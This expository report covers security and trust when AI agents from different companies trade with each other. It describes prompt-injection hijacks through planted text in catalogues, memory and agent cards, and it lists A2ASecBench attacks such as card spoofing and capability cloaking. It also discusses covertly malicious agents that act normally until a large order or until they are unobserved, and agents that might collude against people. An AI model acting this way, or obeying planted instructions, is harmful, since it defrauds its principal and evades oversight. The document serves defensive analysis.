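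A covertly malicious agent can avoid most of this by behaving normally until a large order arrives. If it fills 30 small orders honestly and steals on the 31st, it sets off no more alarms during the first 30 than an honest agent would. Only the theft itself can be detected, so an alarm helps only if it holds the payment. A malicious supplier can also send odd but harmless requests to learn what triggers the alarm. For a similar reason, Reid and colleagues advise marketplaces to keep the triggers for some automatic shut-offs secret.

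An honest supplier can check its own agent for hidden aims with what Reid and colleagues call honeypot evaluations, though a malicious supplier has no reason to run them. The supplier runs the same task several times, telling the agent in different runs that it is being tested, that the task is real or that nobody is watching. If the agent behaves differently between runs, something may be wrong. The tests should include large orders, since an agent that is waiting for a large order before it misbehaves may pass every test on small ones.

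### Losses before revocation

Once the manufacturer decides to cut off an agent, further losses depend on how quickly the agent's permissions end. Suppose the manufacturer's own purchasing agent can place four orders a minute, each for up to $200, using a token that lasts 15 minutes. An outsider who hijacks the agent just after it receives the token can place 60 orders, worth up to $12,000, before the token expires. A cumulative budget of $1,000 would stop the agent after five $200 orders.

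The $12,000 assumes that the agent doesn't get another token. In practice, a hijacked agent can renew its token like any other until somebody notices the hijack. Without a budget, the possible loss is

orders per minute × limit per order × (minutes to notice + minutes for the cancellation to take effect).

If the manufacturer takes two hours to notice, the loss can reach $108,000. Replacing the 15-minute token with a five-minute one reduces this only to $100,000. The budget still limits the loss to $1,000, as long as a new token doesn't come with a new budget.

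The manufacturer can cancel a token before it expires by adding it to a revocation list that suppliers download. Or suppliers can ask the manufacturer about each order as it arrives.

| Method | Longest delay once the manufacturer cancels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token that expires after 15 minutes | 15 minutes | work stops if the system that renews tokens fails |
| Revocation list downloaded every hour | 60 minutes | an attacker who blocks the download keeps the old list in use |
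| Live check on every order | almost none | if the checking system fails, suppliers must refuse orders or accept them unchecked |

At four orders a minute, the hourly list allows up to $48,000 of orders after the cancellation. Short expiry suits tokens that agents use constantly, while lists are more practical for certificates that last for months. The manufacturer can also combine the two by listing a certificate as cancelled and refusing to issue new tokens for it. In a design like AgentKernel, this also ends every permission the agent has passed on.

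A cancellation can still come too late for a deal already under negotiation, as in the earlier example of the agent that bought servers above its new limit. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent confirm its authority immediately before committing. They also suggest that both agents first send structured statements of the terms, which their principals can compare.

### Recovering from a stolen key

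Suppose the supplier has removed the attacker and wants its customers to trust it again. It would first issue new keys, but customers can't rely on an announcement signed with the old private key, because an attacker who copied that key could have signed it.

Garratt (2018), in *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security*, explains how two parties can recover from a compromise. The goal is post-compromise security, which he and his co-authors defined in 2016. It means that one party has a security guarantee about its communication with another, even though an attacker has already compromised the other's secrets. Garratt shows two ways to achieve this, although it seems impossible because anyone with the supplier's private key can do whatever the supplier can.

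The first applies when the attacker could use the key for a while but never copied it, for example because the key was in protected hardware. The attacker may have collected signatures to use later. In the handshake described earlier, it could have had the hardware sign a temporary public value gᶻ whose secret z it knows, then presented the signature weeks later. Requiring each signature to cover a fresh random number from the other side prevents this attack. InterSAGE's handshake appears to lack this protection.

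The second works even if the attacker has copied the key. The two companies keep a shared secret v and update it in every session:

new v = H(old v, g^(a×b)),

where g^(a×b) is the value that both sides compute from their temporary secrets. Each session key also depends on v, so the private key alone is no longer enough to impersonate the supplier. Even an attacker who has copied v is locked out after one session that it does not interfere with, because it cannot compute g^(a×b) from the messages it sees. Signal, the protocol that encrypts WhatsApp messages, updates its keys in a similar way.

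If the attacker runs a session in the supplier's name before the real supplier does, the manufacturer's copy of v changes and the real supplier's next message fails, which alerts both companies. But an option to reconnect with only the certificate would undo the protection. Garratt found that Signal's predecessor, TextSecure, had this kind of weakness. It changed its keys regularly, but its usability features let someone with only the long-term key impersonate the key's owner.

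Changing an agent's key does not stop an outsider who has hijacked the agent with planted text. The outsider never needed the key, because the kernel signs the hijacked agent's requests with whichever key is current.

### Restarting with a clean memory

Many agents keep notes between tasks, and a planted instruction in those notes can hijack the agent again after a restart. A fuller recovery could go like this:

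1. The company stops the agent and cancels its credentials.
2. It copies the agent's memory and logs for the investigation.
3. It finds the page or message that contained the planted text and blocks it, since the agent might otherwise read it again.
4. It starts a new agent from approved software, with new keys and an empty memory.
5. It rebuilds the memory from records the old agent could not change, such as the order system. A person reviews anything else before restoring it.
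6. The new agent starts with a small budget, which grows as its work passes checks.

Searching the old memory for bad notes is riskier than starting with an empty one. If a reviewer has a 95% chance of catching each planted note and the attacker left ten, there is a 40% chance that the reviewer misses at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A full review is also slow. If an agent writes 50 notes a day, reading a month's worth at a minute each takes 25 hours. Restoring a backup from before the hijack avoids this work, but only if the company knows when the hijack began. If the harness has labelled each note with its origin, as FIDES does with data, the company can delete just the notes that came from outside text and keep the rest.

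Customers also need a way to resume trade with a repaired supplier. The supplier's reputation score recovers slowly, but the manufacturer doesn't have to wait for it if the supplier can show what it repaired. The manufacturer could start with a $400 prepayment and double it after each good delivery, so that the prepayment would pass $8,000 after five deliveries. A covertly malicious supplier would pass this test too, so the manufacturer should still never advance more than the deal justifies.

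### When to reset an agent that seems fine

A company may not know that an outsider controls its agent. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of something, such as a computer or a password. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, but each move uses resources, and neither player knows who is in control until it moves. Each tries to be in control for as much of the time as possible without using too many resources.

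Suppose the supplier resets its agent every d days. An outsider attacks every a days, where a is at least d, without knowing when the resets happen. The chance of an attack between two resets is d/a, and on average the outsider then keeps control for half of that interval. It therefore controls the agent for d/(2a) of the time. If a takeover costs as much as c days of control are worth, the outsider's net gain, measured in days of control per day, is

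d/(2a) − c/a = (d/2 − c)/a.

Attacking loses money if d, the number of days between resets, is less than 2c, where c is the cost of a takeover divided by the daily value of control. For example, if control is worth $100 a day to the outsider and a takeover costs $300, c is three days, so attacking loses money if the supplier resets the agent more often than every six days.

An attacker who learns the schedule can strike right after each reset and keep control until the next one. To make the attack unprofitable, the supplier would then have to reset more often than every three days or reset at random times. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that with the right kind of randomness, knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help the attacker.

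Cheaper resets greatly reduce the time an attacker has control. Suppose control is also worth $100 a day to the supplier, and each side chooses the best interval it can, given the other's. The attacker then controls the agent 1.7% of the time if a reset costs $10, and 85% of the time if it costs $1,000. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend virtual machines, which a company can rebuild from a clean copy more easily than a physical server. Restarting an agent should also be cheap, especially if the agent keeps little in memory.

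The model fits an outsider who wants lasting control, for example to read every quote the supplier sends. It is less useful for an attacker who wants to steal $8,000 once, since the theft can take less than a minute. A takeover may take almost no effort if the agent regularly rereads a web page where the attacker has planted text. No practical reset schedule would then deter the attacker, so the supplier has to block the page.

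### Logs, notices and undoing orders

To work out which orders to undo, both companies need records that nobody has altered since the hijack. Each harness can chain the hashes of its log entries, as attestation does with software components, so that changing an old entry changes every later hash. If each company signs its latest hash and sends it to the other every hour, neither can rewrite anything more than an hour old without the other finding out. This doesn't catch entries that were false when they were written. As Reid and colleagues explain, signing a record commits a company to its accuracy but doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

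Comparing logs can also reveal a stolen signing key. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that a thief can use a stolen decryption key without leaving a trace, whereas using a stolen signing key produces messages that the key's owner can disown. If the supplier sends the manufacturer a daily list of the orders it has received, the manufacturer can spot any it never placed.

A company that discovers that its agent has been hijacked should tell its counterparties which agent and keys to stop trusting and when the hijack may have begun. It should sign the notice with a key the agent doesn't hold and send it to a person. Counterparties should confirm the notice through a phone number they already have before acting on it, because an attacker could send a false one to stop a rival's trade. A supplier that regrets a low price might also falsely claim that an outsider had hijacked its agent. The contract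 can discourage this by making the company whose agent signed the order pay to undo it.

How much the companies can undo depends on how far the order has gone. Money in escrow can go back to the buyer, and the supplier can cancel an order it hasn't started. But Reid and colleagues note that the other side may already have shipped goods, set aside stock or hired subcontractors. Sharing a confidential drawing is even harder to undo, because its owner can't make the recipient forget it. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree on a joint response to data leaks before one happens.

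Warnings from other customers would make a hijack much easier to recognise. Suppose 20 customers deal with the supplier's agent on the same day, using the detector from the first example. If the agent is sound, they can expect one false alarm between them. If it is hijacked in every session, they can expect 18 real ones. Without shared warnings, each customer sees at most one alarm, which is probably false. The comparison assumes that false alarms are independent, but customers who use the same detector may all get the same false alarm.

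Reid and colleagues want marketplaces to require members to report incidents to each other, since other members may otherwise have to discover the problem themselves. Companies whose agents meet through a web search have no such agreement. Reid and colleagues also say that the infrastructure to monitor whole populations of agents in open environments does not currently exist. The manufacturer can at least require its own suppliers to notify it of incidents, but it will not hear from their other customers.

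### People as the last check

When automatic checks leave doubt, a company can ask a person to approve the order. This works only for a small share of orders. If an agent places 240 orders an hour and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all would take 60 people.

People are also poor at noticing that their own agent is deceiving them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with an agent they had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, the agent inflated a travel company's price to steer the user towards its competitor. Each participant did three of nine tasks and saw one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

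In a study by Li and colleagues, only 8.6% of participants noticed anything when the warning was a single notice at the start. This rose to 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted their work. Only 2.7% could say what the attack was with the notice, and 17.2% with the alert. These comparisons need some caution because the paper's method describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60.

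The alert helped most when the answer was easy to check. The share of participants who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% when they had to compare travel options. Technical experts noticed the attack slightly less often than other participants, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Many people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

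The alert might work less well in real use, because it appears only when something has flagged the agent's output as suspicious. With the detector above, 85% of alerts would be false, and people might learn to dismiss them.

The study did not test formal approval. Its participants were trying to finish a task, whereas an approver knows that their job is to look for problems. Still, the results suggest that the earlier estimate that a person catches half of all fraudulent orders may be too high. If approvers catch only 25%, approval at the same cost pays for itself only if someone attempts fraud at least once every two and a half years, rather than once every five. If they catch 8.6%, it pays for itself only if there is more than one attempt a year.

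Approvers will probably do better with a specific question that they can answer without the agent. "Does this account number match the one on last year's invoice?" takes a minute to check, while "Does this order look right?" is easy to answer yes without checking anything. Practice may also help. In Li and colleagues' study, over 90% of participants who saw reminders or alerts and noticed an attack said they would be more careful in future, but the study did not test whether they were. The manufacturer can measure this by mixing staged frauds into the orders awaiting approval and counting how many its staff catch.

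## Current frameworks, and one transaction followed from start to finish

Each mechanism described so far protects only part of a transaction, so a company whose agent trades with strangers has to combine several. Some recent frameworks recommend combinations, and others define the common formats that two companies need before their agents can trade.

### Six bases of trust

In November 2025 Hu and Rong compared the main agent protocols and sorted the grounds for trusting another agent into six kinds. The table applies them to the parts supplier, using the evidence from earlier sections.

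| Basis | What the buyer relies on | If the supplier's agent is hijacked | If the supplier is covertly malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed credentials | a certificate from an issuer it trusts | still valid | valid if the company is real |
| Self-description | the agent's own list of its skills | unchanged | may be false |
| Proof | signatures, attestation or proofs of computation | mostly still pass | catch swapped software and edited outputs |
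| Stake | a deposit the supplier can forfeit | does not deter the outsider | deters if it is large and detection is likely |
| Reputation | earlier customers' ratings | still good | honestly earned or bought |
| Constraint | limits on what an agent can do | caps the loss | caps the loss |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough, and the table supports that conclusion. They recommend four tiers of checking. Self-description and credentials are enough for reading public information. Small, reversible payments also need signed instructions and a small deposit. Actions with serious consequences need attestation, proofs or several independent validators, plus a stake that matches the worst possible loss. Where lives are at risk, all the mechanisms are used and people take part in the decision.

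Their main advice is to guard high-impact actions with proof and stake. This protection is weaker against a hijack, because a hijacked agent can still supply valid proofs and the outsider who hijacked it does not own the stake. If planted text makes the supplier's agent ask for payment to a new account, a constraint, the buyer's register of approved accounts, stops the payment.

Hu and Rong's detailed guidelines are better than their headline conclusion. They require hard limits and minimal permissions for agents that run on language models, and they acknowledge that stake works poorly against an attacker who is willing to lose it. They support their conclusions by argument and did not test any combination of mechanisms.

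### A2A

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open standard that Google introduced in April 2025 for agents at different companies to find each other, exchange messages and hand over tasks. The Linux Foundation took it over two months later. In August 2026 A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced a move to the Agentic AI Foundation. Contact between two agents works like this:

1. The supplier publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address that describes its agent's skills and how to connect to it.
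2. The buyer's software fetches the card, and usually the buyer's model reads the descriptions in it.
3. The buyer's agent logs in by whichever method the card lists.
4. The buyer's agent sends a message. The supplier's agent replies or opens a task, which it later marks as completed, failed or waiting for more information.

In version 1.0, the first stable specification, a card has 14 fields, eight of them compulsory. The fields for login methods and the supplier's signature are optional. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims or instructions aimed at the buyer's model. An Agentic AI Foundation guide also advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input.

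Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for cards on 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid ones. Two people judged the text of each card and agreed on 282 harmless cards, 27 suspicious ones and one malicious one. The malicious card included an instruction to models that "Einstein", the agent it advertised, "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools. The labels describe the cards' text, not the agents' conduct, so a fraudster's plainly worded card would count as harmless.

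Language models without tools also screened the cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 doubtful cards and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged almost half of the harmless ones, which would shut out many honest suppliers.

Even a company that turns on every optional safeguard is not fully protected. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) models the A2A specification as 37 states and 76 transitions, and identifies 11 attacks that break none of its rules. In one, an attacker adds tasks to another customer's conversation and reads its accumulated contents, because the specification does not tie a conversation to its owner. In another, an agent in the middle of a chain collects login credentials, because A2A checks identity only between neighbouring agents and those further along cannot tell who made the original request. Lotfi and colleagues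 reported these two attacks to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes. The findings concern the specification, and a careful company can close some of the gaps in its own software.

The Agent Name Service covers part of what A2A leaves open. It ties each version of an agent to a web domain its operator controls and records the registration in a public log, according to *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* from It's FOSS. A buyer can check that the registration exists, that nobody has revoked it and that the agent holds the matching key. The service does not set what the agent may do, and a fraudster can register an agent under their own domain.

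Many more companies support A2A than visibly use it. Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?* cites a Linux Foundation count of more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026, up from about 50 at launch. Rijo (2026) reports in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that only five of 22 AI firms use it. The 310 public cards also suggest limited use, although the search would miss agents on private networks. A buyer looking for parts on the open web will therefore find few suppliers through A2A.

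### AP2 and ERC-8004

The Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, comes from Google, PayPal and other companies. It centres on the mandate, a signed record of what the principal has authorised. According to Hu and Rong, writing in November 2025, a mandate can include a spending cap, a summary of the purchase and whether a person was present. The agent never handles the card number. At that time, AP2 relied on lists of approved participants.

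A mandate settles whether the manufacturer agreed to a payment, which helps in a dispute, but it does not show that the agent had good reasons for the purchase. If the manufacturer signs a broad mandate for "machine parts, up to $8,000", a hijacked agent can spend the money on useless parts without violating the mandate. A mandate that names one supplier, one order and one price makes such misuse much harder.

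ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering and rating agents, has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a lasting entry that can link to an agent card. The reputation registry collects ratings, and the validation registry records outside checks, such as repeating an agent's work. Each agent lists the kinds of evidence it can provide, but a buyer benefits only if it insists on that evidence. Xiong and colleagues found that in May 2026 the ratings were cheap to fake and the validation registry had no confirmed deployment.

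| | What it lets a buyer check | What it leaves to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | the agent's address and login method, and the card's signature if there is one | whether the card is true, and what the agent may do |
| AP2 (November 2025) | who authorised a payment, and within what limits | whether the purchase makes sense and the goods arrive |
| ERC-8004 | that an agent has a lasting entry, and what others have recorded about it | which ratings to believe, and whether to require outside checks |

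None of the three would notice that planted text had hijacked an agent.

### Attacks on A2A's sample agents

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how well an A2A system resists attack. They built the system from A2A's official sample code, with a host agent that passes users' requests to three other agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They set it up for travel, healthcare and finance. They tried six attacks, then repeated four of them with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails filtering what users sent to the host.

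| Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | publishes near-copies of a genuine card | 82–83% | not reported |
| Capability cloaking | runs functions that its card does not mention | 100% | not reported |
| Half-open tasks | starts many tasks and never supplies the missing information | 100% | 85–91% |
| Endless cycles | makes tasks that keep sending work back to each other | 100% | 66–73% |
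| Request forgery | gets an agent to open a private internal address | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script injection | returns a document with a hidden script | 100% | 91–94% |

The card-spoofing figures are averages over several models, each of which had to tell the genuine card from ten near-copies. Random guessing would fail 10 times out of 11 (91%), so the models did only slightly better than chance. The buyer's harness should therefore check the web address against a trade register instead of asking the model which card looks right.

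The rates of 100% are less alarming than they appear, because the tests used sample code, which is meant to show developers how a protocol works and has few defences. Li and colleagues also counted cloaking as successful if the system did not detect the hidden functions, and the samples include no check for them. A script injection counted as successful once the marked document reached the user's side, whether or not a browser ran the script. Still, the hidden functions cut the system's score on ordinary tasks from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and by somewhat less in the other two fields.

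The filter did best against request forgery, where a private address in the message is easy to recognise. It did badly against half-open tasks because each request looks innocent and the harm comes from the number of requests. Li and colleagues recommend limiting how many unfinished tasks each customer can have and how often agents can pass a job around. Ordinary software can enforce both limits. The same kinds of attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on two other systems for connecting agents, so the weaknesses are not unique to A2A.

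### Two guides for companies

Two guides from 2026 explain how companies can apply zero trust to their own agents. The first, *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), comes from an industry association and covers who an agent is, what it is doing, what data it takes in and gives out, where it can go, and what happens if it goes wrong. It requires the company to be able to stop any agent within a second.

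Agents gain autonomy through four levels named after jobs. An "intern" can only read and report. After at least two weeks, it can become a "junior", which proposes actions for a person to approve. After four more weeks, and with over 95% accuracy, it can become a "senior", which acts first and notifies people afterwards. After eight weeks as a senior, and with over 99% accuracy, it can become a "principal" and work alone within its field. Each promotion also requires a security review, evidence of business value, a record without critical incidents and approval from named managers.

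Waiting periods this short reveal little about rare failures. An agent that causes one critical incident a year on average has an 86% chance of getting through eight weeks without one (e^(−8/52)). A covertly malicious agent can wait out the period, and a hijacked one keeps the level it has earned. The framework also requires adversarial testing only for principals, although senior agents can already issue refunds and reorder stock. The manufacturer would do better to test its purchasing agent with planted instructions before the agent can spend anything.

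Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) is a guide for security and risk managers. It recommends cryptographic identities, permissions for each task and protection of an agent's memory against planted entries. Its three tiers (Foundation, Advanced and Optimized) are based on a company's experience and risk tolerance, whereas the Cloud Security Alliance's levels are based on the agent's record. The guide also includes an eight-phase plan that runs from identity to memory safeguards.

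Neither publisher reports a controlled test. The Cloud Security Alliance describes one unnamed healthcare team, whose staff approved more than 95% of an agent's recommendations without changes. That case involved no attack and no comparison with another method. Both publishers' recommendations are also connected to products or services for sale. Anthropic sells the models that many agents run on, and its announcement promotes its product Claude Security. MassiveScale.AI, which maintains the Agentic Trust Framework's specification, offers training, certification and help with adopting it. The controls are mostly standard security practice, so these commercial ties are a reason to want independent tests rather than to reject the advice.

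### ARIA's Scaling Trust

ARIA is spending nearly £50 million on a programme on dealings between agents with different owners. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), says that agents need intelligence, alignment with their users' wishes, and the ability to coordinate with others. ARIA believes it can work on coordination separately and make headway "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents", but the thesis offers no experiment to support this belief.

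The evidence in earlier sections supports part of the claim. Secure coordination can contain a misaligned agent, but it does not make it a good representative of its principal. A payment limit or an escrow arrangement works regardless of the agent's goals, provided the agent cannot change it. A misaligned agent can still accept bad terms or choose the wrong supplier, and enforcement then binds its principal to the deal. Huang and colleagues found that selfish agents often miss the best joint outcome even when contracts are enforced.

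ARIA also wants agents to design their own security protocols. Alignment is harder to set aside here, because a misaligned agent could build in a weakness and exploit it later. ARIA warns in the thesis that agents skilled in cryptography might collude against people.

The programme's Arena should produce better evidence. ARIA's web page *Scaling Trust* describes it as a physical site in Britain where agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, and red teams will earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses in them. The prize pool is several million pounds, and ARIA expects to open the Arena in early 2027.

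According to the thesis, ARIA will score agents both on completing their tasks and on keeping to their security rules. Red teams will earn points only by making other agents break those rules. This would test agents against people who adapt their attacks, which most of the experiments described so far did not do. The tests may reveal less about fraud that takes a long time to set up, since a team competing for regular prizes has little reason to behave well for a year before one large theft.

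### The $8,000 order with every safeguard

Suppose the manufacturer combines these mechanisms for its first order from the unfamiliar supplier. The dollar figures below are calculations based on the assumptions in earlier sections, not measurements.

1. Discovery: the purchasing agent finds the supplier's agent card. The manufacturer's harness compares the company's name and web address with a trade register.
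2. Authentication: the two harnesses exchange certificates and sign each other's random numbers with keys that neither model can read.
3. Negotiation: the agents bargain by message. The purchasing agent cannot pay or sign, and can only fill in a draft order.
4. Authorisation: software compares the draft with the price limit, the manufacturer's own delivery address and an open request from its factory for those parts. An employee approves the order, which takes $15 worth of time. The harness then signs the contract and a mandate for one payment at the agreed price.
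5. Payment: the money goes to an escrow agent from the manufacturer's own list, for a fee of $80. The escrow agent will release it only to an account that the supplier's finance department has signed for. Either company can cancel within 48 hours, before the supplier starts work.
6. Delivery: the carrier confirms that the crate has arrived, and the warehouse measures 22 parts that it picks at random.
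7. Dispute: if the two sides disagree about the parts, an inspector named in the contract decides who gets the money.

A2A can carry the first three steps, and AP2 can supply the mandate. The two companies have to provide most of the other checks themselves.

If everything goes well, the manufacturer keeps $405 of the $500 it hoped to save. If the order fails and the money comes back, it loses $395, which is $95 for safeguards plus $300 for the delay. It therefore needs a 49.4% chance of honest performance (395/800) to break even, compared with 94.1% when it paid in advance with no protection.

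### When the seller's agent is hijacked

An outsider has planted text that controls the supplier's sales agent. Discovery and authentication go normally because the card, certificate and keys are genuine. During the negotiation, the sales agent writes that the supplier's bank account has changed. The manufacturer's harness rejects the change, and an employee phones the supplier at the number listed in the trade register.

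If the supplier can restart its agent quickly, the order continues and the manufacturer loses only the time for the call. Otherwise the manufacturer cancels and loses at most $395. But the outsider may already have any drawings the manufacturer sent, so the manufacturer should send only the drawing for this part, and only after the contract is binding.

The outsider could also try to steal the parts by giving the supplier's warehouse a false delivery address. The supplier can prevent this by taking the address from the signed order. If it doesn't, it loses the parts and the manufacturer gets its money back. The supplier also bears the loss if the outsider has stolen the finance department's key, because the parts arrive and the escrow agent pays the wrong account.

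### When the buyer's agent is hijacked

This time the supplier is honest, but an outsider has planted an instruction in the catalogue the purchasing agent reads, telling it to have the crate sent to another address. That address ends up in the draft order, and the harness rejects the order because the address is not the manufacturer's.

The outsider may instead want to do damage, or to help a firm that sells overpriced parts. If the agent drafts an order for parts nobody needs, the harness finds no matching request from the factory. But if the agent overpays for the right parts, the harness stops the order only if the price exceeds the limit. With the $8,500 limit used earlier, overpaying could wipe out the whole $500 saving.

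Escrow gives no protection here, because the supplier delivers exactly what the signed order says and is entitled to its money. Without the request from the factory, the manufacturer would therefore depend on people noticing a useless order. If the employee catches 25% of such orders and the 48-hour period catches 86% of the rest, the average loss is about $810 per useless order. The loss would be higher if whatever fooled the employee also fooled the person who reads the cancellation notice.

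The hijacked agent can also leak any file it can open. None of the seven steps limits this, so the manufacturer has to restrict which files the agent can open.

### When the seller is covertly malicious

The supplier is a real company that intends to cheat, and its agent behaves perfectly until delivery. Nothing in the first five steps reveals that intent, and the supplier may well have good ratings.

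If the supplier ships nothing, the escrow agent returns the $8,000 and the manufacturer loses $395. The supplier does better by sending poor parts. If 10% of the parts in a large crate are bad, the warehouse's sample of 22 usually includes at least one. If only 5% are bad, the chance of finding one falls to 68%, so about a third of such crates pass and the manufacturer pays roughly $400 for useless parts. A fixed deduction for each bad part would avoid a dispute over such a small sum.

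A flaw that measurement cannot reveal is more serious. Parts made of low-grade steel may have the right dimensions but crack after six months, long after the escrow agent has paid. The loss can exceed the $8,000 price, because the cracked parts may damage the machines around them. The manufacturer can test the steel, or leave 10% of the price in escrow for a year, but that $800 would cover only a small part of such damage. To recover the rest, the manufacturer needs insurance or a supplier it can find and sue.

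| Step | Seller's agent hijacked | Buyer's agent hijacked | Seller covertly malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | genuine card passes | trade register exposes an invented supplier | real company passes |
| Authentication | genuine keys pass | genuine keys pass | genuine keys pass |
| Negotiation | origin check blocks the new account | agent cannot pay or sign | plausible offer passes |
| Authorisation | order is sound and passes | address, factory request and price limit block most bad orders | order looks sound and passes |
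| Payment | escrow pays only the signed account | cancellation period catches some bad orders | escrow holds the money |
| Delivery | supplier ships to the address in the signed order | parts match the order and pass | carrier and random sample expose missing or very bad parts |
| Dispute | phone call and logs show what happened | supplier can enforce the signed order | inspector decides on a refund or deduction |
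| Loss that remains for the manufacturer | up to $395, plus any drawing already sent | up to $500 in overpayment, plus any file the agent could open | $395 if nothing arrives, about $400 for a slightly bad crate, possibly over $8,000 for a hidden flaw |

The safeguards are not worth buying for every order. If a share f of orders fail, the manufacturer gains an average of $(500 − 8,500f) per order without them and $(405 − 800f) with them. The two are equal when f is 95/7,700, or about 1.2%. If the supplier fails less often than that, the manufacturer does better on average without the safeguards, provided it can afford an occasional $8,000 loss. The calculation leaves out leaked drawings and hidden flaws, which these safeguards do little to prevent.
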